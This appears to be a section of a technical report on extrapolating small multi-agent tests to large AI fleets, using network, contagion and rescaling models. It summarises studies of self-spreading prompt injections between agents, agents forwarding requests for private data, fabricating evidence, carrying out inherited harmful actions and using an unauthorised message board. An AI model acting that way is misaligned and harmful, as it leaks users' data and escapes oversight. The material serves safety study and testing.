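Most of the calculations so far assume a well-mixed population, in which any agent can meet, copy or replace any other. That assumption often holds in a test where a dozen agents share one workspace. In a fleet of 50,000, most agents may deal with only five or ten others, while a few coordinators deal with thousands. A variant can then spread only along the links between agents, and the pattern of those links affects how likely it is to take over and how long that takes.

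### Copying between neighbours

In *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005) studied the Moran process on a network, where a copy can replace only an agent linked to the original. They proved that if every position receives copies equally often, a variant with a fixed advantage has the same chance of taking over as in a well-mixed population. Rings and regular grids meet this condition. A variant with a 10% advantage therefore has about a 9% chance of taking over a fleet of 50,000, whether each agent can replace any other or only its two neighbours in a ring.

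Takeover is much slower in the ring, however, because only the agents at the two ends of the variant's stretch can replace a resident. With a 10% advantage, a successful takeover takes about 310 generations in a ring of 50 agents, compared with 39 in a well-mixed group. In a ring of 50,000, it takes about 525,000 generations, compared with 189. A forecast based on a well-mixed test could therefore be right about the chance of takeover but underestimate its duration by a factor of almost 3,000.

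### Stars and master copies

In a star, one hub is linked to every other agent, and the others (the leaves) are linked only to the hub. A fleet might resemble a star if a coordinator keeps adopting setups from successful workers and passing its own setup back to them. To get from one leaf to another, a variant must first spread to the hub and then spread from the hub before something else overwrites it there. The variant's advantage helps at both steps, so in a large star a success ratio of r works like r². A 10% advantage therefore acts like a 21% advantage, and a single copy at a random position takes over with a probability of about 17% instead of 9%. Networks that help better variants and hinder worse ones in this way are called amplifiers of selection.

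Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2018), in *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations*, showed that a takeover needs on the order of N² log N copying steps in a star, compared with N log N in a well-mixed population, because the hub is copied only about once per generation. For a variant with a 10% advantage in a fleet of 50,000, a takeover in a star would take roughly five million generations. Among all 11,117 possible networks of eight agents, they found that the star gave the highest chance of takeover and the well-mixed group gave the shortest time.

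Adding hubs to the star makes takeover much faster. Tkadlec and colleagues proved that a large group linked only to a much smaller group can approach the star's chance of takeover with far less delay. With 50,000 workers and about 1,360 coordinators, a takeover would take around 37 times as long as in a well-mixed fleet, compared with tens of thousands of times as long with a single hub.

These results assume the variant starts at a random position. A variant that arises from a copying error usually starts at the hub, where most copies land, and the next copy soon overwrites it. Tkadlec and colleagues found that in that case the star suppresses selection, meaning that differences in success matter less.

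The order of copying and removal matters just as much. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2019), in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation*, studied a process that removes a random agent and then replaces it with a copy of one of its neighbours, favouring the more successful ones. In a star network, each outer agent is linked only to the hub, so a removed outer agent is always replaced by a copy of the hub, however successful the hub is. By their formula, a variant with a 10% advantage in a star of 50,000 agents has a 0.0022% chance of taking over, barely more than the 0.002% for a variant with no advantage. If the process instead begins by choosing an agent to copy, favouring successful ones, the chance is almost 8,000 times as high. A tester who reproduced the fleet's links but not its copying rule could therefore mistake a network that strongly suppresses the effect of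 an advantage for one that amplifies it.

The master file in the earlier example is the extreme case, because every agent's setup descends from one source that nothing can overwrite. Lieberman and colleagues showed that a variant then takes over only if it arises at the source, so its chance of taking over is 1/N however large its advantage. If there are two such sources, no variant can take over. More generally, *Maintaining diversity in structured populations* (2025) notes that one-way links can make a population take extremely long to become uniform.

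### Games between neighbours

Contact structure can also reverse the direction of selection when success depends on an agent's partners. Suppose a cooperative agent pays a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, and agents copy only from their partners. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, derived a condition for any network under weak selection. If t₃ is greater than t₁, selection favours cooperators when

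b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

Here tₙ is the average time two random walkers take to meet if they start at opposite ends of a random n-step path. Tracing two agents' setups back through earlier copies is like following two such walkers, so if the walkers meet quickly, the agents probably have the same type. If every agent has k partners and the fleet is much larger than k, the threshold is k.

Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to give a partner 5. In a fleet of 50,000 where every agent has four partners, selection favours this agent because the benefit exceeds the threshold of about 4 times the loss. In a test of 50 agents that all interact with each other, selection opposes it, however large the benefit. If the tester instead gave each of the 50 agents four partners, the threshold would be about 4.6, and selection would favour the agent as it does in the fleet.

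Small changes in layout can also affect whether cooperation has an advantage. Cooperation of this kind never has an advantage in a star, but Allen and colleagues found that it does in two large stars joined at their hubs if b/c is above 2.5.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence for language models in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents using response probabilities measured from four models. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words, trying to match each other, and each agent remembered its last five encounters. With one model, QwQ-32B, agents that had four partners took up to 12 times as long to agree as a well-mixed population. With 16 partners they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference was no more than 5%.

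The same word usually won on every network. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, only two had different winners on different networks. In one, GPT-4o chose between "she" and "he". "She" won every run in well-mixed populations of 10,000 or more, but when each agent had four partners, "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

For one word pair, Llama 3.1 agents never reached agreement in a well-mixed population but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. The effect disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every interaction, so a test needs to reproduce how long agents keep their partners as well as how many they have. For most of the models, it also took fewer committed agents to overturn a convention on a network than in a well-mixed population.

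### When contagion takes off

A standard way to study variants that spread through messages is to treat each infected agent as the start of its own branch. An agent is infected if it has adopted the behaviour and can pass it on. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects while most others are still uninfected. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate R by multiplying the number of agents that receive an infected agent's output before that agent recovers by the chance that each recipient adopts the behaviour.

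If R is below 1, each outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) agents. The average is two agents at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9, whether the fleet has 5,000 agents or 50,000.

If R is above 1, an outbreak may still die out early by chance. Suppose the number of agents that each infected agent infects follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when there are many contacts and each has a small chance of transmission. Let z be the chance that an outbreak takes off. The original agent starts R × z successful branches on average, and the chance that it starts none is e^(−Rz). Therefore

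z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

At R = 1.5, z is about 58%.

The same equation gives the share of a large fleet that a successful outbreak reaches, if contacts are random and no agent catches the contagion twice. When a share z has been infected, an agent has received on average R × z transmissions, so the chance that it has escaped infection is e^(−Rz). With R = 1.5, an outbreak has a 58% chance of taking off and, if it does, reaches about 58% of the fleet, whatever the fleet's size. More starting points raise the chance of takeoff (to almost 99% with five separate first cases) but not the share of the fleet reached.

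The chance of takeoff is much lower if a few agents do most of the spreading. Suppose only one agent in ten passes anything on, but each of these infects 15 others on average. R is still 1.5 and an outbreak that takes off still reaches 58% of the fleet, but only 5.8% of outbreaks take off. If ten tests each started with one randomly placed case, more likely than not none would take off.

How quickly an operator finds and cleans infected agents also matters. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how contagion spreads when each agent has five contacts per cycle, using measured success rates of 40% to 84%. If the operator cleans 5% of infected agents per cycle and cleaned agents can be reinfected, about 95% of the fleet ends up infected even at the lowest success rate. By the same formula, cleaning half of them per cycle would reduce the infected share to about 37%. In a test of twelve agents, that is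 only four or five, and the contagion ends if the operator happens to clean them all before they infect any others. In a fleet of 50,000, it is more than 18,000, and the operator would practically never clean them all in time by chance.

### What a dozen agents can show

In a fleet of 50,000 with R = 1.5, outbreaks that take off are easy to distinguish from those that fail. Failed outbreaks reach between two and three agents on average, successful ones reach about 29,000, and almost none end in between. A group of twelve has no such gap. If an infected agent has the same chance of infecting each of the other eleven, and R is again 1.5, about a third of outbreaks reach between three and eight agents. Such a result could be a failed outbreak that happened to spread further than usual or a successful one that ran out of agents to infect.

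A single test also gives little evidence of whether R is above 1. The contagion would reach at least three of twelve agents 72% of the time with R = 1.5, but also 39% of the time with R = 0.8, which is too low for a large outbreak in any fleet. By the NIST formula used earlier, a tester would need about 16 separate tests to distinguish these two values, and many more if R were close to 1. Recording who infected whom would provide more information than the final count. Early transmissions deserve the most weight, because later ones become rarer as the group runs out of clean agents.

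Published experiments are often this small. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a model of error spread to networks of five agents, using 20 five-round trials per layout. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on, using six agents working on a shared coding project. They developed these ideas in groups where the first infected agent could message everyone. The ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass them to the rest. A test that puts every agent one step from the source can therefore overstate how far a contagion would travel in a fleet.

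Attacks can still spread through long chains of agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), attacks carried in shared documents reached 60–80% of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna in larger simulated workplaces, through chains of up to eight handovers. A test of six agents allows at most five handovers before the attack must return to an agent it has already reached.

Tests of single agents can also greatly underestimate the chance of adoption. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks, and the agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal runs. When the agents took over unfinished work in which a harmful action was the next step, they carried it out in 40–95% of runs. The researchers did not test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on. If they always did, R would exceed 1 even at the 40% rate if each infected agent handed its work to three others.

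### When R grows with the fleet

If each agent has the same number of contacts in the test and in the fleet, R does not depend on fleet size. An early example is *Agent Smith* (2024), the simulation of up to a million agents mentioned at the start. Agents chatted in random pairs, so each had one partner per round whatever the population size. An infected agent could infect its partner only when it was the one asking questions, which was half the time. If transmission succeeded 80% of the time and no agent recovered, the number of infected agents would initially grow by 40% per round in a population of any size.

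A channel that everyone reads changes this, because each new agent is another possible recipient for every message. Suppose an infected agent has a 0.001 chance of infecting any given reader before it recovers. R is then approximately 0.001 × N:

| Agents on the channel | R | Chance that an outbreak takes off | Share reached if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0 | – |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
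| 1,500 | 1.5 | 58% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the test of 50, the first infected agent would infect nobody 95% of the time. Even a perfect measurement of R in that test would mislead the company if it assumed R stayed the same in the fleet. To predict R in the fleet, the company would need the chance of transmission per pair of agents and the number of agents on the channel after deployment. R stops growing if each agent has time to read only a fixed number of messages, so the company also needs to know how many readers a typical message gets as the channel fills up. Ranking messages by popularity could still give a few of them a very large audience.

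The company may not know about every channel. The message board that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used in July 2026 was unauthorised. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of deploying agents for evaluations and found that agents with separate tasks could sometimes exchange information through shared networks or files. One common setup, with its default settings, let data pass between two supposedly separate environments. Another setup blocked the same kind of transfer by giving each session its own network.

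### Contagion on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested contagion on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, and each acted for a human user. They woke every few minutes and could post in a public forum, vote on one another's posts, send private messages and trade. Many had weeks of conversation history, which short laboratory tests lack.

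In one experiment, the researchers sent one agent a message that asked for private data and told the agent to forward the request. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. Huang, Payne and colleagues later wrote in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that such messages had passed through more than 100 agents, but the original study reports only six.

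Each agent chose one new recipient, so R could not exceed 1 and the number of agents forwarding the message at any moment did not grow. With six successes in six attempts, the forwarding rate could still be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the average chain would end after two or three agents. The experiment shows that a message can keep moving without further help from the attacker, but not how far it would have spread across the whole platform.

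A false claim in the public forum reached more agents. The researchers manipulated one agent into accusing another of suspicious behaviour and nudged a few others to support the accusation. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, with one agent writing 108 of them. Some agents invented further evidence. Because the researchers had prompted several agents, the number of participants cannot be used to estimate R.

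Resistance spread through the forum too. One agent wrote a statement about protecting privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to the ideas they tested. If a share m of the agents is fully immune and contacts are random, R falls to R × (1 − m), so stopping large outbreaks requires m to be at least 1 − 1/R. At R = 1.5, one third of the agents would need to be immune. In the shared-channel example with 50,000 agents, where R is 50, the figure would be 98%.

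## Simulating a large population with a small one

A test with only 50 or 500 agents may still be able to reproduce some of the behavior of a population of 50,000. Population geneticists face the same problem, because simulating every member of a large population can take too much computing. They simulate a smaller population and strengthen selection and mutation to compensate, a method called rescaling. Testers can instead leave the agents unchanged, measure how they respond to one another, and calculate what an infinitely large population would do. They can also test groups of several sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger populations.

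### How rescaling works

To simulate N agents with a smaller number, choose a factor C, and then:

1. Divide N by C.
2. Multiply each variant's advantage, s, and the rate at which variants arise, u, by C.
3. Divide the number of generations by C.

Suppose a variant with a 0.1% advantage arises once per million agent-generations in a fleet of 10,000 agents. To simulate 1,000 generations of this fleet with C = 100, a modeller would run 100 agents for ten generations, with a 10% advantage and one new variant per 10,000 agent-generations. Both populations have Ns = 10 and Nu = 0.01. The simulation shrinks by a factor of C², from ten million agent-generations to 1,000.

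The justification comes from the diffusion approximation, which treats the variant's share, x, as if it moved smoothly instead of one agent at a time. In the Moran process, selection changes the share by about s × x(1 − x) per generation, and chance adds a random change with a variance of about 2x(1 − x)/N. Let f be the probability density of the share, which describes how likely each value of x is at time t. It then obeys

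∂f/∂t = (1/N) × ∂²[x(1 − x)f]/∂x² − s × ∂[x(1 − x)f]/∂x

The first term describes how chance spreads out the possible shares, and the second describes how selection shifts them. Measuring time in units of N generations multiplies both terms by N, so the first no longer contains N and the second contains N and s only as the product Ns. Two populations with the same Ns therefore follow the same equation, but the larger one takes proportionally more generations. New variants add a term that depends only on Nu.

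*The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth, 2026) traces this principle to a 1960 paper by the geneticist Alan Robertson. According to the 2026 paper, the principle applies only when shares change slightly per generation and the population is large enough for the possible shares to lie close together. In a group of 50 agents, for example, the share can only move in steps of two percentage points.

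### What carries over to the large population

Johri and colleagues worked out how rescaling affects many quantities. The ones that matter most for agents are:

| Quantity | In the small simulation | To get the large population's value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of takeovers over the whole run | The same | No conversion |
| Share of a harmful variant that keeps arising (about u divided by its disadvantage) | The same | No conversion |
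| Generations until takeover | C times fewer | Multiply by C |
| Chance that one copy takes over | C times higher | Divide by C |
| Average success lost to harmful variants | C times higher | Divide by C |
| Variance in success between agents | C² times higher | Divide by C² |
| Generations until a variant dies out | Depends on ln N | No simple conversion |
| Number of variants present at one time | Depends on ln N | No simple conversion |

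The number of new variants that arise per generation does not change. Each one is C times as likely to take over, but the run has 1/C as many generations, so the number of takeovers stays the same.

The time until a variant dies out in the small population can't be scaled up by multiplying it by C, because most variants disappear within a few generations in a population of any size. By the Moran formulas, a neutral variant that dies out lasts about 8.8 generations on average among 10,000 agents and about 4.2 among 100. Multiplying 4.2 by C = 100 would give about 420 generations, almost 50 times too many.

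A small simulation contains fewer rare variants than the large population it represents. If Nu stays the same, the number of neutral variants in a population is proportional to ln N + 0.68, so a simulation of 100 agents would contain 47% fewer than a population of 10,000. The missing variants are the rarest, since no variant can make up less than 1% of 100 agents. Small random samples from the two populations would be more alike than the populations themselves, because a sample from the large population would rarely include those variants either.

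### How far a population can shrink

The fixation formula for a constant advantage shows what happens when C is too large. For a fleet of 10,000 and a 0.1% advantage (r = 1.001), it gives these values:

| C | Agents simulated | r in the simulation | Chance of takeover after dividing by C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.001 | 0.00100 | – |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.00099 | 0.9% too low |
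| 100 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.00091 | 9% too low |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.00050 | 50% too low |

When Ns is large, a single copy takes over with probability of about s/(1 + s). Rescaling and converting back changes this to s/(1 + Cs). The error depends on Cs, the advantage in the small simulation, and is small only if that advantage is well below 1.

The errors are larger for a harmful variant. With a 0.1% disadvantage in the same fleet, the variant's true chance of spreading to every agent is about 4.5 in 100 million. Rescaling with C = 100 gives a value 35% too low. With C = 1,000, the disadvantage becomes 100%, so no agent ever copies the variant. Johri and colleagues give the example of a 10% disadvantage, which would become a meaningless 1,000% with C = 100.

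A modeller can choose C by deciding how much error to accept. In the example with a 0.1% advantage, an error of at most 1% allows C = 11, or about 900 agents, and at most 10% allows C = 112, or about 90 agents. *Robust forward simulations of recurrent hitchhiking* (Uricchio and Hernandez, 2013) presents a method of this kind for genetic simulations. It calculates in advance how stronger selection would distort the result and finds the smallest population that keeps the error within a set tolerance. The method assumes that successful variants rarely spread at the same time. When many spread at once, it no longer reproduced the large population, because rescaling also changes how much the variants compete.

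For a fleet of 50,000 agents and a test of 50, C is 1,000, so a 1% advantage would become 1,000%, which is far too high. If a 9% error is acceptable, only advantages below about 0.01% could be rescaled this far. But a tester who only needs the chance that one copy takes over does not have to rescale a 1% advantage. That chance is about 0.99% among both 1,000 and 10,000 agents, so a test of 1,000 agents with the advantage unchanged is enough.

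Rescaling can also correct a misleading small test. In the note-format game, selection favoured the new format among 100 agents but opposed it among 1,000, where a single copy had a 0.056% chance of taking over. A tester could run 100 agents but make them respond ten times as strongly to payoff differences, raising the selection strength from 0.1 to 1. The general fixation formula then gives a single copy a 0.61% chance, below the neutral benchmark of 1% for a group of 100. Dividing by ten to estimate the chance among 1,000 agents gives 0.061%, which is 9% above the true value. The tester would still need about 4,500 runs to show that the chance in the small group is below 1%.

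### Rescaling in practice

Dabi and Schrider (2024) compared rescaled simulations with full ones in *Population size rescaling significantly biases outcomes of forward-in-time population genetic simulations*. Most of their models had 10,000 individuals, each with a genome of 25 million base pairs, and they rescaled these by factors of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They usually ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of model and factor. Beneficial mutations had a 5% advantage, and harmful ones had disadvantages of varying size.

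They first trained classifiers to tell from a simulation's results whether it had been rescaled. A classifier that learned nothing would be right 50% of the time. In the model with neutral, harmful and beneficial mutations, classifiers using only fixation times were 100% accurate even at a rescaling factor of 2. But the average fixation time for neutral mutations had changed by only about 1%, so a difference can be easy to detect and still too small to matter. When all mutations were neutral, fixation times gave the classifiers no useful information at any factor.

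They also measured the size of the errors after converting the results back to the original scale. This table shows how far the rescaled averages were above (+) or below (−) the full ones:

| Model and outcome | Factor 2 | Factor 5 | Factor 10 | Factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types: share of beneficial mutations that fixed | −6% | −24% | −48% | −73% |
| Neutral and harmful: share of harmful mutations that fixed | +4% | +23% | +63% | +141% |
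| Neutral and harmful: fixation time of neutral mutations | −4% | −19% | −49% | −85% |
| One beneficial mutation: its fixation time | −0.7% | +7% | +15% | +32% |
| Neutral only: fixation time | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

Harmful mutations fixed too often in these simulations, whereas the Moran formula predicts that rescaling should make them fix too rarely. The formula considers one variant at a time, but in Dabi and Schrider's model many harmful mutations occurred together. Each individual received on average about 0.45 new harmful mutations per generation at full size, and nine at a rescaling factor of 20. When Dabi and Schrider made harmful mutations much rarer, the error at that factor fell from 141% to 37%. Agents that often rewrite their own instructions could cause the same problem, because each agent in the small simulation would collect C times as many changes per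 generation.

Doubling the original population to 20,000 while keeping the same factors hardly changed the errors in fixation. This fits the Moran calculation, in which the error depends on how strong selection becomes in the simulation.

Johri and colleagues responded to this and other criticism by defending rescaling within limits. They agree that it fails when rescaled selection is too strong, and they attribute another group of errors to recombination, the exchange of genetic material between chromosomes. Two distant genes already separate half the time, which is the maximum in most organisms, so rescaling cannot multiply that rate by C. Organisms that reproduce asexually do not have this problem, and agents copied whole, with all their instructions and memory, resemble them. The problem could arise if new agents took parts of their instructions from several others.

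Short events also limit C. If a fleet shrinks for five generations after an outage, C has to be below five for the simulation to include at least one generation of the smaller fleet. If only 200 agents remain, C = 1,000 would scale the population down to 0.2 agents.

Johri and colleagues recommend checking whether theory predicts how the quantity of interest changes with C and, if it doesn't, comparing results at several values of C. Dabi and Schrider found that ten runs at each scaling factor were often enough to estimate the average error, but not when each run contained few mutations. In their model with all types of mutation, rescaling by a factor of 5 kept most errors below 15% and made the simulation about 14 times faster.

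### The mean-field limit

Rescaling is meant to keep chance as important as it is in the large population, whereas the mean-field limit, the equation that the shares follow as N grows without bound, leaves out chance. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (Kara and Martins, 2023) derives this limit for agents that reconsider their choices at random times and switch with a probability that depends on the current shares. In a large population, the growth of a type's share is the rate at which agents switch to it minus the rate at which they switch away. The replicator equation is one example of such a limit.

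Suppose agents simply respond to what others do. Let h(x) be the response function, the chance that an agent chooses an action when a share x of the others has chosen it. If each agent reconsiders once per unit of time on average, the mean-field equation is

dx/dt = h(x) − x

The action spreads where h(x) > x and declines where h(x) < x. A tester can estimate h(x) by showing individual agents different histories, without running a large group. Researchers have used mean-field equations in this way for naming games, in which agents try to agree on a word.

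Kara and Martins prove that the variance of a share after a given time is at most proportional to 1/N, which matches the earlier result that chance fluctuations shrink as 1/√N. For example, if each agent independently has a 50% chance of choosing an action, the share choosing it typically differs from 50% by about seven percentage points in a group of 50 and by 0.2 points in a fleet of 50,000.

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, give a bound for a whole period. With two types in one population, the chance that the variant's share is ever ε or more away from the mean-field path during a fixed period is at most

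2 × e^(−cε²N)

for large enough N. Here c is a positive constant that does not depend on N. Doubling N squares the exponential factor, so if it is 1% for one fleet, it is 0.01% for a fleet twice as large.

The theorem does not specify c or how large N must be. Kara and Martins give a bound with explicit numbers, but it is extremely conservative. Suppose each agent reconsiders once a day on average, and the variant's share grows by 0.4 × x(1 − x) per day. For a one-day forecast and a tolerance of seven percentage points, their bound applies only above about 54,000 agents. At that size, it guarantees only that the probability of a larger error is below about 72%, although random variation would typically move the share by about 0.2 points. A tester would learn more about the likely error by simulating the measured response function at fleet size, which takes little computing.

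The bounds of Benaïm and Weibull and of Kara and Martins cover a fixed period, so they do not describe rare escapes from a stable state. The chance of an escape during that period falls towards zero as N grows, and the limiting equation contains no escapes. Given unlimited time, escapes do happen, as when chance eventually removes one type from a stable mixture, but the wait for one can grow exponentially with N, as in the note-format game. Calculating how likely these escapes are requires large deviations theory, which *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) develops for such populations.

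Mean-field forecasts are also of little use for a variant with only a few copies, which can easily die out by chance. In a fleet of 50,000, an error of one percentage point is 500 agents, 100 times the five variant agents in the opening example.

Agents' behaviour must also depend on N only through the shares. Benaïm and Weibull exclude cases where agents work out their own best replies in a small population but imitate others in a large one. Agents could break this condition if a larger fleet fills their context with more messages and they then read only the most popular ones. A response function measured in the small group would then be wrong for the fleet.

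Measurement error does not shrink with fleet size either. Suppose the response function h(x) crosses the line y = x at a threshold of 20%, where its slope is 1.5. If the tester's estimate of h is two percentage points too high, the threshold will appear to be 16%, because the estimated threshold shifts by the error in h divided by (slope − 1), which here is 2 / 0.5 = 4 points. It takes about 1,500 trials to estimate h at the threshold to within two points with 95% confidence.

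### Testing at several sizes

Even without a complete model, running groups of several sizes can show whether a result depends on N. *Emergence of supercoiling-mediated regulatory networks through the evolution of bacterial chromosome organization* used this check. It simulated bacteria with a small population and a high mutation rate, then ran more simulations with populations 10 and 100 times larger, lowering the mutation rate each time to keep the product of mutation rate and population size constant.

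To forecast beyond the largest test, the tester must also choose a curve to fit. Some quantities follow a simple curve. In the earlier example of spite, residents earned 2.78 on average in a group of 10 and 2.96 in a group of 50. These averages lie on a straight line when plotted against 1/(N − 1), and the line approaches 3, the correct limit, as N grows.

Other trends change direction or level off outside the tested range. With a 1% advantage, a single copy has a 10.5% chance of taking over a group of 10 and a 1.6% chance in a group of 100. Extending a straight line through these values on logarithmic scales to 10,000 agents would give a forecast of 0.035%. This is about 28 times too low, because the chance levels off at about 1% once the group is much larger than 100. Fitting the Moran formula to the same two results would give the right answer because the formula includes the levelling-off.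 In the note-format game, a line through the results for 50 and 100 agents would even lead a tester to predict that selection favours the new format more strongly as the fleet grows.

Running several values of C and extending the trend back to C = 1, as in the same method, can reduce the errors from rescaling, but Dabi and Schrider's results show that it can also increase them. In their model with all types of mutation, the share of beneficial mutations that fixed was 48% too low at C = 10 and 24% too low at C = 5. Extending a straight line through these two results to C = 1 gives a value about 6% too low. For the fixation time of neutral mutations, however, the error was −3.4% at C = 20 and +1.9% at C = 10. A straight line through those results gives a value almost 7% too high at C = 1, which is worse than using either result alone.

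Testers can check the curve by fitting it to smaller groups, predicting the result for the largest group they can run, and then running that group. Magistrali and Shani did this kind of test when they used groups of 12 to predict the results for groups of 24 and 48. A correct prediction supports the curve only up to the largest size tested, so testers still need a reason to expect the curve to hold at the size of the fleet.

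### Which parameters of an AI test can be rescaled

A geneticist can multiply every rate in a simulation by changing a few numbers, but many of the rates in an AI test come from how the models behave.

The operator's copying rule is the easiest part to rescale. If better scores increase an agent's chance of being copied, the tester can make that chance respond C times as strongly to the same difference in scores without changing the agents. But the tester cannot multiply differences in skill the same way. If residents complete 90% of their jobs and a variant completes 90.9%, multiplying the gap by 100 would require the variant to complete 180%.

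The tester can also plant variants more often, but this raises their share of the group. With C = 1,000, a test of 50 would contain five variants, like the fleet in the opening example, but their share would be 10% instead of the fleet's 0.01%. If a variant needs a certain share to succeed, it starts far closer to that share in the test than in the fleet. The tester should not rescale the threshold itself, because it describes how success depends on the share.

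A model's natural error rate is harder to change. A weaker model or more random sampling would produce more errors, but probably different ones, and could also change how the other agents respond. A tester could insert recorded errors at a higher rate, but the test would then miss any errors that no one has observed yet.

Persuasiveness is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. In the shared-channel example, an infected agent had a 0.001 chance of infecting any given reader. To represent 50,000 readers with 50, the tester would have to multiply this chance by 1,000, raising it to 1, and every message would infect every reader. Showing each reader the same message 1,000 times would not be equivalent, because an agent that has rejected a message once may be more likely to reject it again.

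Processes inside an agent do not speed up either. Three months divided by 1,000 is about two hours, which is too short for an agent to build up three months of notes. The tester could start the agents with notes from real deployments, but those notes would not reflect what happened during the test.

If an operator's copying rule drives the spread of variants that differ only slightly, researchers can rescale a test fairly well by making the rule more sensitive, planting variants and running fewer generations. If the spread depends on errors, persuasion or accumulated memory, it is safer to leave the agents unchanged, measure their responses and use those measurements to simulate the large population.

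## Experiments that vary the number of language-model agents

Several research groups have run the same task with different numbers of language-model agents, which directly tests whether small groups predict large ones. Larger populations settled on one outcome more reliably in some experiments but stopped agreeing altogether in others. The result depends largely on how much of the population each agent sees.

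### The naming game

In a naming game, agents try to agree on a word without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play it, and Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then varied the number of players. Each interaction has four steps:

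1. The simulation draws two agents at random from the whole population.
2. Each agent picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each agent adds both words and the result to its memory, which holds its last five interactions.

The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a wider population, so agents have no reason to seek agreement with anyone but their current partner. Memories start empty, so an agent's first choice reflects the model's initial preference.

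Running thousands of live agents would have required too many answers from the model. One run with 10,000 agents, each starting 20 interactions, would need 400,000. But when agents choose between two words and remember up to five interactions, only 1,365 memories are possible, including partly filled ones. Flint and colleagues extracted the model's probability of choosing each word given each memory. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these stored probabilities.

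In the study's 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues checked this shortcut by asking Microsoft's Phi-4 for 1,000 full answers at each of 64 memories. The answers differed significantly from the stored probabilities in four cases, about as many as expected by chance. They also ran live groups for three combinations of model and word pair, 20 or 50 times at each size, and the results closely matched the simulations. With so few runs, the live groups could have missed small errors.

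The main experiments used four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven word pairs, mostly with 1,000 runs per condition. Populations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London.

### How the outcome changes with size

In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some of the agents' existing preferences, reversed others, and created preferences among agents that had none. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups running QwQ-32B or Phi-4 settled on "her", and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

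As populations grew, they settled on one of the two words more and more often. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" are an example. The last column below gives the number of runs a tester would need to show that groups of that size don't choose the two words equally often, with the same limits on error as in the earlier NIST calculation:

| Agents | Runs that ended on "African" | Runs needed |
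|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | about 200 |
| 10 | 72.0% | about 38 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 6 |

The preprint gave 62.6% rather than 59.9% for three agents. With either figure, a single test of three or ten agents would often end on the wrong word. Repeating the small test solves this problem and doesn't have to use more agents than testing large groups, since 200 groups of three contain 600 agents, as do six groups of 100.

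Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" initially preferred "straight". The collective preference reversed to "gay" only in groups of six or more, so a tester who ran groups of five would miss the reversal however many times they repeated the test.

The group size at which the outcome became certain also varied widely. Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" always settled on the same word, even in pairs, whereas QwQ-32B agents choosing between "Black" and "White" remained somewhat unpredictable in groups of up to about 10,000. A test of 50 agents would be large enough for the first case but far too small for the second.

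For two other word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", Llama populations beyond a certain size agreed less often. A small test could therefore show agents settling on one word even though a large fleet would keep using both.

Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, told Quadir that testing one group size is not enough and that "you have to sweep the range". The naming-game results support this, because a single agent's first choice does not show the group size at which the outcome will reverse or become certain. Stored response probabilities make such a sweep practical for agents with short memories, but the number of possible memories grows about fourfold with each extra interaction. There are 1.4 million for ten interactions and 1.5 trillion for twenty, so a tester could not measure how an agent with months of notes responds to every possible memory.

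### Why large populations become predictable

Flint and colleagues explain the results with a mean-field equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term removes agents from memory k, because every interaction updates an agent's memory. The second term sums over all the ways an agent can end up with memory k. Two agents drawn at random have memories i and j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that their meeting leaves the first agent with memory k. An agent whose memory stays the same appears in both terms, so its contributions cancel.

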